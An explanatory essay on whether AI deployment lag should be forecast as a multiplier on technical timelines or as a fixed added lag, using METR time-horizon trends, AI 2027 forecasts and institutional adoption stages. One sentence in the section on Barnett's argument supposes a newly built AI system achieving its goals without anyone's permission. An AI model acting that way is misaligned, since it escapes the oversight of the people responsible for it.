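# Deployment lag as a multiplier on AI timelines

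## What the multiplier claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing most office work as well as the people who do it now. Hospitals, companies and regulators can take years to let a capable system into a job, and usually take longer to let it work with nobody checking. Forecasters who care about jobs or economic growth therefore need to estimate a second, later date for when such systems will be in use. They usually add a number of years to the first date. Another method is to multiply the time until the ability exists by a factor that grows with the number of hurdles a working system must clear before it can work unsupervised.

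The capability date is when an AI system first exists that can do a given job to a stated standard in testing. The use date is when AI systems do that job in real institutions, at a stated level of autonomy and spread. For example, Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that AI systems that match human accuracy at medical diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years to come into wide use. In those years regulators approve the system, clinics fit it into their routines and doctors learn to work with it.

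The lag depends on the level of autonomy. In supervised use, AI does the work and a person approves or can correct each consequential step, as when software reads every chest scan at a hospital and a radiologist signs each reading. If the hospital dropped the signatures, the use would be autonomous, meaning that no person approves individual steps. The three to five years cover only the time until wide use. Part of that time goes to training doctors, so doctors are presumably still involved at the end of it, and autonomous use would come later.

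Supervision is also common for AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners about agents in production. They found that 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the figures are partly the result of practitioners deliberately limiting autonomy to keep their systems stable. The practitioners also named reliability as their main development problem, so it's hard to tell how many of these agents had passed their capability date.

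The deployment funnel is the series of stages that a capable system must pass between the capability date and autonomous use, with some projects dropping out at each. The pass rate of a stage is the share of attempts that go on to the next one. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) describes a six-stage funnel for companies, from choosing a model, through integration and governance, to measurable business value. If 60% of projects pass each stage, just under 5% complete all six. That is about the share of corporate generative-AI pilots that had a measurable effect on profit in the field research Costa cites from MIT's Project NANDA.

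The match proves little, because many other sets of pass rates would also give 5%, and Costa labels the rates in the paper as illustrative. The stages come from Costa's own work putting AI systems into companies, which is not a random sample. The funnel also ends at profit, which a company can earn from supervised use, and it measures how many projects survive, not how long they take.

### The claim in one line

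The claim itself is short:

time to the use date = timeline multiplier × technical timeline

The technical timeline is the time from a stated starting point to the capability date. The timeline multiplier is the time from that starting point to the use date, divided by the technical timeline. For a given technical timeline, a longer deployment lag means a larger multiplier.

Suppose a system that can settle insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk is four years away, and the multiplier for autonomous use in insurance is 2.5. Autonomous use is then ten years away. Someone making this forecast in December 2026 would expect the capability at the end of 2030 and claims settled without a clerk's approval at the end of 2036. The six years in between are the deployment lag. A forecaster who adds a fixed lag to the capability date, regardless of the length of the technical timeline, could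 get the same answer by adding six years. The two methods give different answers only if the four-year estimate changes.

The four years would often come from a trend in the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. A forecaster can extrapolate from a series of such measurements to estimate when AI systems will complete tasks as long as a job demands.

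Evidence for the 2.5 is much harder to find, though there is some that the length of the funnel matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems often need three to five years after matching humans in research. Coding assistants don't need a medical regulator's approval, and fewer hurdles would explain a shorter wait. But the first period starts at release and the second at a research result. Both are also plain numbers of years, so forecasters can't tell from them how long the wait would have been if the technology had taken twice as long to build, which they would need to know to use a multiplier.

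A single multiplier for the whole economy would also average over very different funnels. Costa expects small organisations with simple data and few compliance duties to meet much less friction than large regulated ones, and expects the friction to shrink as tools mature. *AI in 2030*, by the forecasting group Epoch AI, predicts that desk-based research will flourish, with fewer experimental bottlenecks in software and mathematics than elsewhere. For experimental fields, it says the timing of deployment depends on "hard-to-predict sociotechnical choices". A forecaster who sets one multiplier for drug development is therefore guessing about political and institutional decisions as well as the development process.

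### Three events under one name

Forecasters often use one name, artificial general intelligence or AGI, for several different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate three of them:

- Capability existence: the first time that a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
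- Operational deployment: the capability has become part of widely used products or workflows, but broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
- Onset of societal transformation: AI begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on such things as productivity, labour markets or national security.

Capability existence is close to the capability date, except that the capability date requires a test. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled evaluations can always settle whether a broad, real-world capability exists, so people may disagree about whether the lag has begun. Operational deployment is one kind of use date, and it includes supervised use, such as a widely used product in which a person approves every step. Autonomous use therefore has no fixed place in the order of the three events. It could even come after the onset of transformation, if supervised systems raise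 productivity before institutions remove the supervisors.

Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". They can both be right, because computer scientists and AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. The two dates are four and nineteen years from 2026, so either a multiplier of 4.75 or a fixed lag of fifteen years would reconcile them.

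To find out whether the two really disagree, one would have to ask each of them to date the milestone the other has in mind. If the economist also expects the capability around 2030, they agree about the technology and may agree about the lag too. If the economist expects no such system before 2044, they disagree about AI progress, and a multiplier should not be used to hide that. Sarma and colleagues think that definitions account for only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

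The two dates in a 2023 survey of AI researchers can't be used to measure deployment lag until someone separates the effect of question wording from beliefs about deployment. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task, and put the full automation of labour at 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but they also cite the 69-year difference as an example of how much the wording of a question changes the answer. If the difference were read as deployment lag, dividing the 93 years from the survey to the second date by the 24 years to the first would give a multiplier near four.

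The time between the events is not fixed either. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They suggest AI might move faster because companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of those who could use it. It shows how quickly people will try a free chatbot, but has less bearing on how soon an insurer will let software settle claims on its own.

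In some fields, limited use comes before full capability. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the argument that AI will spread like a normal technology, cites the need for field trials as a major reason self-driving cars have taken so long. Developers had to put cars on real roads to gather the data that trained the next version of the software, so part of what looks like deployment lag was already in the technical timeline. Multiplying such a timeline would count some of the delay twice.

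### Where the idea comes from

The idea of stretching timelines for deployment owes much to a 2021 LessWrong post by Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting. Barnett gave three reasons to expect transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution) later than most forecasters did. First, most technologies take decades to matter widely after their invention. Second, regulation would slow AI further, as it had slowed nuclear power. His third reason, about capability, was that people were overestimating how general the methods of the time were, much as researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had overestimated what computer chess would lead to. Barnett found it "a bit difficult to see" transformative AI arriving within fifty years, and thought these effects would add a few decades even to fairly optimistic forecasts.

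One objection is that the date of invention matters most, because a dangerous system is dangerous before it is widely used. A reader who summarised the post replied on Barnett's behalf that people can keep intervening until a technology has wide effects, so the date of those effects matters more for decisions. That reply fails if a newly built system can quickly achieve its goals without anyone's permission.

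Several readers accepted the direction of the argument but disputed the size of the effect. Two of them thought deployment and regulation justified adding about five years. One also complained that the argument proved too much, since it would apply equally to smartphones or reusable rockets, and anyone who had made it forty years earlier would by then have been forecasting transformative AI within ten years. Steven Byrnes questioned the lag itself, arguing that an AI able to do every part of a human job could step into existing roles as a skilled immigrant does.

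In later replies under the post, Barnett explained more clearly why institutions would wait. He argued that large corporations would not appoint an AI chief executive merely because a language model behaved like one. They would first need to be very confident in its reliability, because people have vast informal knowledge of how reliable humans are and very little about AI. He pointed to regulators who doubted Tesla's driver-assistance system even though it seemed to do the right thing in perhaps more than 99% of situations. This is the best argument in the exchange for a funnel, since it explains why people might not trust a system until it has a long record of supervised work. It also attributes the delay to people's beliefs about a system, which can lag well behind what the system can do.

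In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), Barnett had already cut the delay he expected from regulation from twenty years to between three and ten, though he still thought other forecasters underrated it. He changed his views on capability more, because he now thought that language models reasoned better than he had believed and that he had underestimated the returns to scale. His median date for transformative AI became about 2047, and the most likely single date was about 2035. Assuming no coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or basic error in his thinking, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039.

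Those two dates are 25 and 17 years after 2022, a ratio of about 1.5, but the ratio is not a deployment multiplier because the extra years account for catastrophes and the chance of error as well as regulation. Barnett's milestone was a year in which world output grows by more than 30%, so even the earlier date depends on heavy use of AI. He added that AI could be general and dangerous well before it affected growth that much.

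A more recent estimate, from the blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), isolates the lag better. Alexander defined the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, and gave a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Alexander reasoned that personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure, so ten years is a fair middle guess. Almost all of the probability beyond ten years comes from regulation. The gap could be shorter because a sufficiently able AI could do much of the work of installing itself, whereas companies adopting computers had to hire IT departments to do that work.

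Alexander's most likely scenario has capable AI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Those dates are five years and eleven to thirteen years from 2026, which gives a multiplier between 2.2 and 2.6. However, Alexander arrived at the dates by estimating a gap in years, so the multiplier is a by-product of them.

Barnett also described the lag in years. A forecaster can build a timeline multiplier from arguments like these and a funnel like Costa's, but it is a modelling choice with no standard source or agreed value, not an established model. The arguments support a lag, and give some reason to expect a longer one where there are more stages to pass, but they do not show that the lag should grow with development time. For instance, it isn't obvious why a regulator would need longer to approve a system that took ten years to develop than one that took two.

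## Multiplying the timeline or adding years

Write T for the technical timeline in years, m for the timeline multiplier and L for a fixed lag. The two methods are:

use = m × T

use = T + L

For any single forecast, a multiplier and a fixed lag are interchangeable. If the original timeline is T years, a multiplier of m adds a lag of (m − 1) × T years, and a fixed lag of L years is equivalent to a multiplier of 1 + L/T.

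The two methods give different results when the forecaster revises T. Moving the capability's date by a year, in either direction, moves the date of use by a year with a fixed lag and by m years with the multiplier, or two and a half in the insurance example. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his previous forecast. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Someone who multiplied that technical timeline by 2.5, counting from a fixed date, would have had to bring unsupervised coding in ordinary companies forward by nearly four years, though those companies had hardly changed in three months. With a fixed lag, the date would have moved by a year and a half.

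### The lag that shrinks as capability approaches

The multiplier's main defect appears when the forecaster counts T from today and keeps m constant. Suppose the capability arrives in December 2030, exactly as forecast in 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Years to capability (T) | Implied lag (1.5 × T) | Forecast use date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4 | 6 years | December 2036 |
| December 2028 | 2 | 3 years | December 2033 |
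| December 2029 | 1 | 18 months | June 2032 |
| December 2030 | 0 | none | December 2030 |

The forecast date for autonomous use moves a year and a half earlier with every year that passes, even though nothing unexpected has happened. On the day the capability arrives, the formula gives that same day for autonomous use, just when a forecaster most needs an estimate of the lag. A forecaster can work out the whole table in 2026, and so can't consistently believe both the method and its first answer. Keeping the forecast at 2036 would mean raising the multiplier to 4 in December 2028 and to 7 a year later, and no multiplier would be large enough on the day the capability arrived.

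The choice between multiplying and adding matters more when timelines are short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that an AI system good enough to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If such a system is one year away, a multiplier of 2.5 gives institutions only eighteen months after it arrives to catch up. A forecaster could argue for eighteen months on the ground that the system might well speed up its own adoption, but the multiplier produces that figure without any argument.

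### Choosing a date to count from

The repair is to count both dates from a fixed starting point. If S is the starting date and C the capability date, then:

use date = S + m × (C − S)

With S fixed at December 2026, C at December 2030 and m at 2.5, the use date is December 2036, and it stays there over time unless C changes. When the capability arrives, the forecast use date is still six years away.

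The multiplier now depends on S, however, so it means very little when quoted without its starting point. If S is December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the capability takes eight years and autonomous use takes fourteen, so the multiplier that gives 2036 is 1.75. If S is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which people usually treat as the start of the field of AI, the multiplier is 1.08. Applying the multiplier of 2.5 from December 2022 would give 2042.

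The choice of S also determines how much a delay changes the forecast. The last column below gives the use date if the capability arrives two years late, in December 2032.

| Starting point | Multiplier that gives December 2036 | Use date after a two-year slip |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2.5 | December 2041 |
| December 2022 | 1.75 | June 2040 |
| December 1956 | 1.08 | February 2039 |
| Fixed lag of six years | none | December 2038 |

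The earlier the count starts, the more the multiplier behaves like a fixed lag. A forecaster who thinks that AI has been in development since 1956, and that long development leads to slow adoption, ends up with nearly the same forecast as someone who just adds six years. The choice between 2026 and 1956 needs a reason from outside the formula, such as a date when development of the particular system began.

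Even with the start date settled, forecasters can change their minds about how things stood on that date. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since tracked how fast events have moved relative to it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's, and calculated that a pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. From a fixed start, a pace of 75% multiplies the scenario's timeline by 1.33. But one of the measures, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, showed a much slower pace than the others. One of the scenario's writers told Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of what the speed-up had been in April 2025, and less because of progress since then.

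### What would justify multiplying

The formula use = a + b × T, where T is the technical timeline, covers both methods. A fixed lag sets b to 1, and a pure multiplier sets a to 0. So to justify multiplying, a forecaster needs a reason for b to be greater than 1, meaning that each extra year of technical timeline delays use by more than a year. There are three candidate reasons.

One kind of friction slows the work from beginning to end. If developers move at 40% of the speed that the forecaster assumed, everything takes 2.5 times as long, so the right correction is a multiplier. Because the slowdown applies at every stage, the forecaster can multiply the time from today without absurd results. But this friction mostly moves the date when the capability arrives. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects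 regulators or cautious companies to hold development to half that speed should double the time remaining. A hospital that takes five years to approve a finished system does not slow the developers, so the forecaster should add those years instead.

Another reason to multiply is that technologies that are hard to build may also be slow to adopt, perhaps because the same complexity causes both. The multiplier would then summarize a correlation, and the right T would be the whole development time, counted from when work began rather than from when someone made a forecast. The record of older technologies could be used to check whether build time has predicted adoption time.

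The third is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take. Forecasters often call it Hofstadter's law, which says that it always takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. If estimates are typically half the true duration, the natural correction is to double them. Counting from today causes no problem here either. Suppose planners estimate four years for a job that will take eight. Halfway through, they will think two years remain, and doubling that gives the correct four. The correction shrinks as the finish approaches because there is less work left to go wrong. The lag in the table shrank because the capability arrived on schedule, which someone who believes in the planning fallacy wouldn't expect.

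### The argument over Hofstadter's law

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 with Oliver Habryka asking the questions, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil argued about whether this correction should multiply a timeline or add years to it. They were estimating when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Cotra's median was thirteen years, Kokotajlo's was four and Erdil's was forty. Cotra and Erdil both thought that Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for Hofstadter's law.

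Kokotajlo suggested that they were treating Hofstadter's law as a multiplier acting over decades, when "add three years" would be closer. One of them agreed with that description, and said that adding was a poor way to lengthen any forecast without a strong reason specific to the field. Kokotajlo's reason was that the planning fallacy affects people who imagine a series of steps and estimate each one. It shouldn't affect people who extrapolate a trend, since nobody halves the slope of historical growth in computing power to allow for Hofstadter's law.

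Kokotajlo doubled only the short scenarios, because they looked like plans while the longer ones looked like trends. In 2023, Kokotajlo found it quite easy to imagine AI that could do the remote jobs by 2025, and doubling those two years to four gave 2027. Adding fifteen years instead seemed very implausible to Kokotajlo. The distinction between plans and trends is good but hard to apply, because most timelines mix the two. For example, a forecaster may extrapolate a trend in test scores and then imagine the steps from the last test to a working employee.

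Erdil offered a case where a multiplier seemed to fit. According to Erdil, who knew of the prediction only secondhand, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If AI instead did so around 2037, Cotra's median, it would have taken about twice as long as Moravec forecast. The multiplier has a natural starting point here, the date of the forecast. But one old prediction is weak evidence for a general multiplier.

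Erdil, the forecaster with the longest timeline, estimated the deployment lag in years. When Cotra asked whether perfect digital copies of a productive person would transform the economy, Erdil said they eventually would, but with a delay of a few years at the median and perhaps as much as a decade, because people wouldn't start using them at once. Erdil didn't tie that estimate to how long the copies took to develop. So the best-known argument for multiplying was about the capability date, not the lag after it.

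Events since have matched Kokotajlo's view better than the multiplier. In Erdil's median scenario, AI would perhaps reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but it took less than two. Erdil also pictured individual AI companies earning around $30 billion a year after ten years. A reader who reviewed the dialogue at the start of 2025 extrapolated that OpenAI would reach that in 2026.

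The argument resumed in 2025, when Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticised the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's forecast split the path to superintelligence into milestones and estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI help. For example, it allowed a median of 3.4 years from AI that outperforms the best coders to AI that outperforms the best AI researchers. It then divided these estimates by the expected speed-up from AI at each stage, which rose from a few per cent to a factor of 2,000. Newman thought a sequence of steps like this was prone to Hofstadter's law, which holds that work always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law itself.

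One of the scenario's forecasters conceded that the criticism was reasonable to the extent that their method resembled planning, in which case they probably had a bias to correct. Ryan Greenblatt argued that the law does not change the estimated speed-up, because a speed-up is the ratio of two durations and human projects overrun too, so the overruns cancel out. The law still applies to the estimate of how long humans would take alone, so a correction to the forecast should lengthen only that estimate.

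Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's forecasters, replied by pointing to a past forecast. In 2022, Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was around 2060, and by 2025 it was around 2031. Correcting for Hofstadter's law would have made the earlier forecast worse. Doubling its 38-year timeline would have given 2098, while Lifland's later view implied multiplying it by about a quarter.

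In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that a history of forecasts erring on the long side is valid evidence for ignoring the law, or even for applying it in reverse. Newman remained cautious because of the gap between AI systems' test scores and their usefulness at work. On this view, recent progress has also revealed how many details remain, so the goal is further away than it seemed, even though AI has advanced quickly. Newman admitted having no real evidence for that. In the original exchange, Newman gave an example of a step that planners might leave out: an AI company could have models that outperform people at every part of AI development and still need time to adopt them throughout the organisation. Newman guessed that this deployment lag, which falls inside a technical timeline, might be immaterial at a leading lab.

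By August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland was glad to have pushed the forecast for a superhuman coder to 2030 when the earlier model's output was December 2028. Lifland still wanted to lengthen the new model's forecasts, but by less because that model was better tested. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a more demanding milestone would be reached in 2027. That forecast could be wrong, but a forecaster who now wants to double AI timelines on principle has to explain why forecasts over the past few years have mostly been too long.

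### A harder requirement adds months

Suppose AI can do a job in testing, but institutions won't let it work unsupervised until it can handle much longer tasks or succeed much more often. If AI capability grows exponentially, a requirement 32 times harder adds a fixed delay of five doubling times rather than multiplying the wait.

If the time horizon doubles every d months, then it grows by a factor of 2 in d months, 4 in 2d months and 8 in 3d months. Growing by a factor of k takes log2(k) doublings, where log2(k) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give k. So if real use needs a horizon k times longer than the test did:

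delay = d × log2(k)

With d = 4 months and k = 32, the delay is five doublings, or 20 months. The formula does not include T, so the same 20 months is equivalent to a multiplier of 2.7 if the original capability is one year away and 1.2 if it is ten years away.

| Required horizon relative to the test (k) | Doublings | Delay if d is 4 months | Delay if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times longer | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
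| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 32 times | 5 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 months | 70 months |

Large disagreements over k lead to only modest disagreements over dates, while disagreements over d lead to proportional disagreements over the length of the wait. Kokotajlo revised both earlier in 2026. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. On a plain exponential with d = 4 months, that saves just over six months. Kokotajlo also cut the estimate of d from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the entire wait by 27%. The model behind the forecast is more complicated than a plain exponential, but changing k still adds or subtracts time, while changing d multiplies the whole wait.

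The size of k was the subject of a long forum argument in 2025. METR had found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and extrapolated that within five years AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time. Newman, in *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* (2025), thought people were reading too much into this and proposed two adjustments. The first raises the required success rate from 50% to 80%, which shortens the horizon about fivefold. The second accounts for METR having timed its tasks on contractors who didn't know the code. In a separate check, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on work the staff had already done, and Newman used ten as a middle value. Together the adjustments shorten the horizon about 50-fold, which adds 5.6 doublings, or about 40 months at seven months each.

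A reply accepted the adjustment for success rate but rejected most of the adjustment for context. It argued that not knowing the code is a huge handicap on a ten-minute task but a much smaller one on a month-long task, because there is time to learn. A person without the background might need two months to do one month's work, or six in a particularly tricky field, so the adjustment should add about one doubling. That makes k about 10 and the delay about 23 months.

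Newman agreed that the handicap fades as tasks get longer but wasn't sure how to allow for it. If tasks that take newcomers 10 and 20 minutes differ by more than a factor of two for people who know the code, then AI is improving faster relative to experienced staff than the published trend indicates. One side's k was five times the other's, and their answers differed by 17 months.

Another forum post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, set the bar at inventing important new ideas, which might take anywhere from a month to the length of a PhD, and concluded that human-level AI might come between mid-2030 and 2040. METR's extrapolation reaches one-month tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. If task length doubles every seven months, four-year (48-month) tasks, about the length of a PhD, would follow a little over three years later, between early 2032 and mid-2034. A date as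 late as 2040 assumes slower growth, or something about invention that longer tasks don't capture.

The formula also assumes that a long enough horizon would be sufficient. METR (2026) has warned that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen. If horizons double every four months for both screen tasks and software, screen tasks lag by 21 to 27 months. METR also noted that OpenAI found no relation between a model's success on a set of freelance software jobs and the jobs' prices, a rough proxy for the hours they need. For such work, k may have no meaning. The AI Futures Project has likewise said it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to its own milestone, the Automated Coder.

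The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for permission. A safety board that meets twice a year, or a law that requires a signature, adds a delay that does not depend on doublings. The formula's result is best treated as one part of the lag, with institutional delays added to it.

### When the gap widens

The argument so far assumes that k is constant. There is some evidence that the gap between tests and real work is growing. If it is, multiplying the timeline is more accurate than adding years.

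Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's measurements would have predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and they partly reflect which tasks staff chose to hand over. But in 2025 Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind METR's original study, had expected a similar divergence. He guessed, in a remark Newman quoted, that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on directly, and every seven months on more realistic ones.

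If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months on tests and every 7 months on real work, and the two horizons start out equal, real work takes twice as long as the tests to reach any given horizon. A technical timeline of four years on tests then becomes eight years on real work, a lag of four years. If the timeline on tests were eight years, the lag would be eight years.

The calculation also survives the passage of time. After two years, the test horizon is about 116 times its starting value and the real one about 11 times, so a gap of about 11 has opened between them. Doubling the two years that remain on the test trend gives four, and closing the gap at seven months a doubling takes another two. That makes six years, which is the original eight less the two that have passed. In general, with d for tests, D for real work and k for the gap on the day of the forecast:

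time to use = (D/d) × T + D × log2(k)

The second term keeps growing as the first one shrinks, and a multiplier counted from today has no such term. A forecaster who wants to multiply could therefore base m on measurements of D and d for a particular kind of work. The resulting forecast would still cover only what AI can do on the job, and approval and reorganisation would take additional time.

Both d and D may change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026–27, with a real possibility that each doubling would instead come faster than the last. If growth accelerates, the same k takes less time the later it comes.

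### Allowing for uncertainty

Nobody knows T or m precisely, and the error in each tends to be proportional, so a forecaster who says four years would be about as surprised by two as by eight. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, describes this kind of uncertainty. Its two parameters are the quantity's median and the standard deviation of its logarithm. The standard deviation is larger when the forecaster is less sure.

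Suppose the timeline T and the multiplier m are independent and lognormal. T has a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8, and m has a median of 2.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Logarithms add when quantities are multiplied, so the product is also lognormal, with a median of 4 × 2.5 = 10 years. The variances of the logarithms add too, so the product's log standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.94. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.28 × 0.94), or about 3.35, gives an 80% interval of 3 to 33.5 years.

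The first of these figures is in line with what forecasters have used. According to Newman, *AI 2027* used a lognormal with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.74. The forecasters also gave a 15% chance that the step would take no time at all, which lowered the overall median to 3.4 years. Someone modelling deployment could use the same method to represent the chance that an institution skips its usual stages.

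For comparison, let the fixed lag L also be lognormal, with a median of 6 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and independent of T. The sum T + L has no simple formula but is easy to calculate numerically.

| Method | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Technical timeline only | 4 years | 1.4 to 11 years |
| Multiplied by an uncertain m | 10 years | 3 to 33.5 years |
| Plus an uncertain L | 11 years | 6 to 20 years |

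Multiplying the technical timeline and adding a lag to it give nearly the same median, about ten years, but different intervals. When the timeline is multiplied, a short timeline implies a short lag, so there is a 10% chance of autonomous use within three years. Adding a lag makes that almost impossible, because institutions still need several years however early the system arrives. At the high end, multiplying means that a long timeline also lengthens the lag. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to retrain for a new occupation in the next three years.

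The medians of the parts are 4 and 6 years, but the median of their sum is 11. The median of a sum of skewed quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians, because one long delay is enough to make the total long. Newman acknowledged this problem when adding up the medians of the steps in *AI 2027*. A forecaster who adds a median lag to a median capability date will make the same mistake, and here the resulting date would be about a year too early.

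The lognormal for m puts about 3% of the probability below 1, which would mean the system is used autonomously before it can do the job. Putting the distribution on m − 1 would avoid this. Treating m and T as independent is a bigger assumption. If institutions use a long technical timeline to prepare, m will tend to be lower when T is long, and a correlation of −0.5 between log m and log T narrows the interval to between 4 and 24.5 years. A fixed lag is an extreme case of this negative relationship, since 1 + L/T falls whenever T rises. If the problems that delay a technology also delay its adoption, a correlation of +0.5 widens the interval to between 2.3 and 43 years.

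In the multiplied forecast, T accounts for about 72% of the variance of the logarithm, so better evidence about deployment would narrow the forecast only a little while the technical timeline remains so uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues considered it likely. He also pointed out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically. Given this uncertainty, some forecasters prefer to widen a forecast instead of multiplying it. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the group's model was too confident in August, when it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. This lengthens the late part of the distribution most, which suits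 a forecaster who worries about unknown obstacles but can't say how large they are.

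## The stages between ability and autonomous use

In the insurance example, six years pass between when a system can first settle claims as well as a clerk and when a company lets it settle them alone. Several groups account for that time, and each has its own reasons to hesitate. The table lists the stages in a typical order, but institutions can change it, and a small firm may get through several stages in one meeting.

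| Stage | Who decides | What they want to see | How an attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on the institution's own cases | The department that would use the system and its technical staff | Good results on local records, run after run | Accuracy drops on local data or varies between runs |
| Cost justification | The budget holder | A total cost below the value of the staff time saved | Too little work to cover the fixed costs |
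| Pilot | The head of the business unit | Faster or better work in a limited trial | Staff ignore the system, or the trial ends without a decision |
| Security and procurement review | Security and purchasing staff | Access controls, logs and contract terms | The system can reach data that its user may not see |
| Legal permission | A regulator, or the institution's own lawyers | The evidence and consent that the law requires | Consent is missing, or the rules don't fit the system |
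| Liability and payment | Senior managers, insurers and funders | Someone who will pay for errors, and a lasting budget | Nobody accepts the risk, or the project money runs out |
| Supervised use | Managers and frontline staff | A record of how often reviewers correct the system | Too few qualified reviewers, or reviewers who approve without looking |
| Removal of per-step approval | A governance committee, sometimes a regulator | A long record with very few serious errors | The record is too short to rule out rare disasters |
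| Spread to other institutions | Each new institution | The same evidence from its own cases | Local data, rules or computer systems differ |

### Reliability, cost and the pilot

Software that did well elsewhere can do worse at a new hospital because hospitals have different scanners, settings and patients. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a proposal for how hospitals can check software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, cites performance losses of up to 24% when researchers tested medical imaging systems on outside data. Community hospitals often lack the money and specialist staff to measure the loss, so some may never find out whether a system works well enough on their patients.

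An average score also hides how failures are distributed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of their measures is consistency, which they calculate for each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds, and then average over all tasks.

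Suppose two agents both score 80%. One always succeeds at the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, so its consistency is 0.36. An insurer could give the first agent the kinds of claim it always gets right, if staff can recognise them, but staff would have to check all of the second agent's work. Newer models may be more consistent than those in the study, but an institution couldn't tell that from average scores alone.

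In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 75% of teams skipped formal benchmarks, partly because few suitable ones existed. These teams relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real work.

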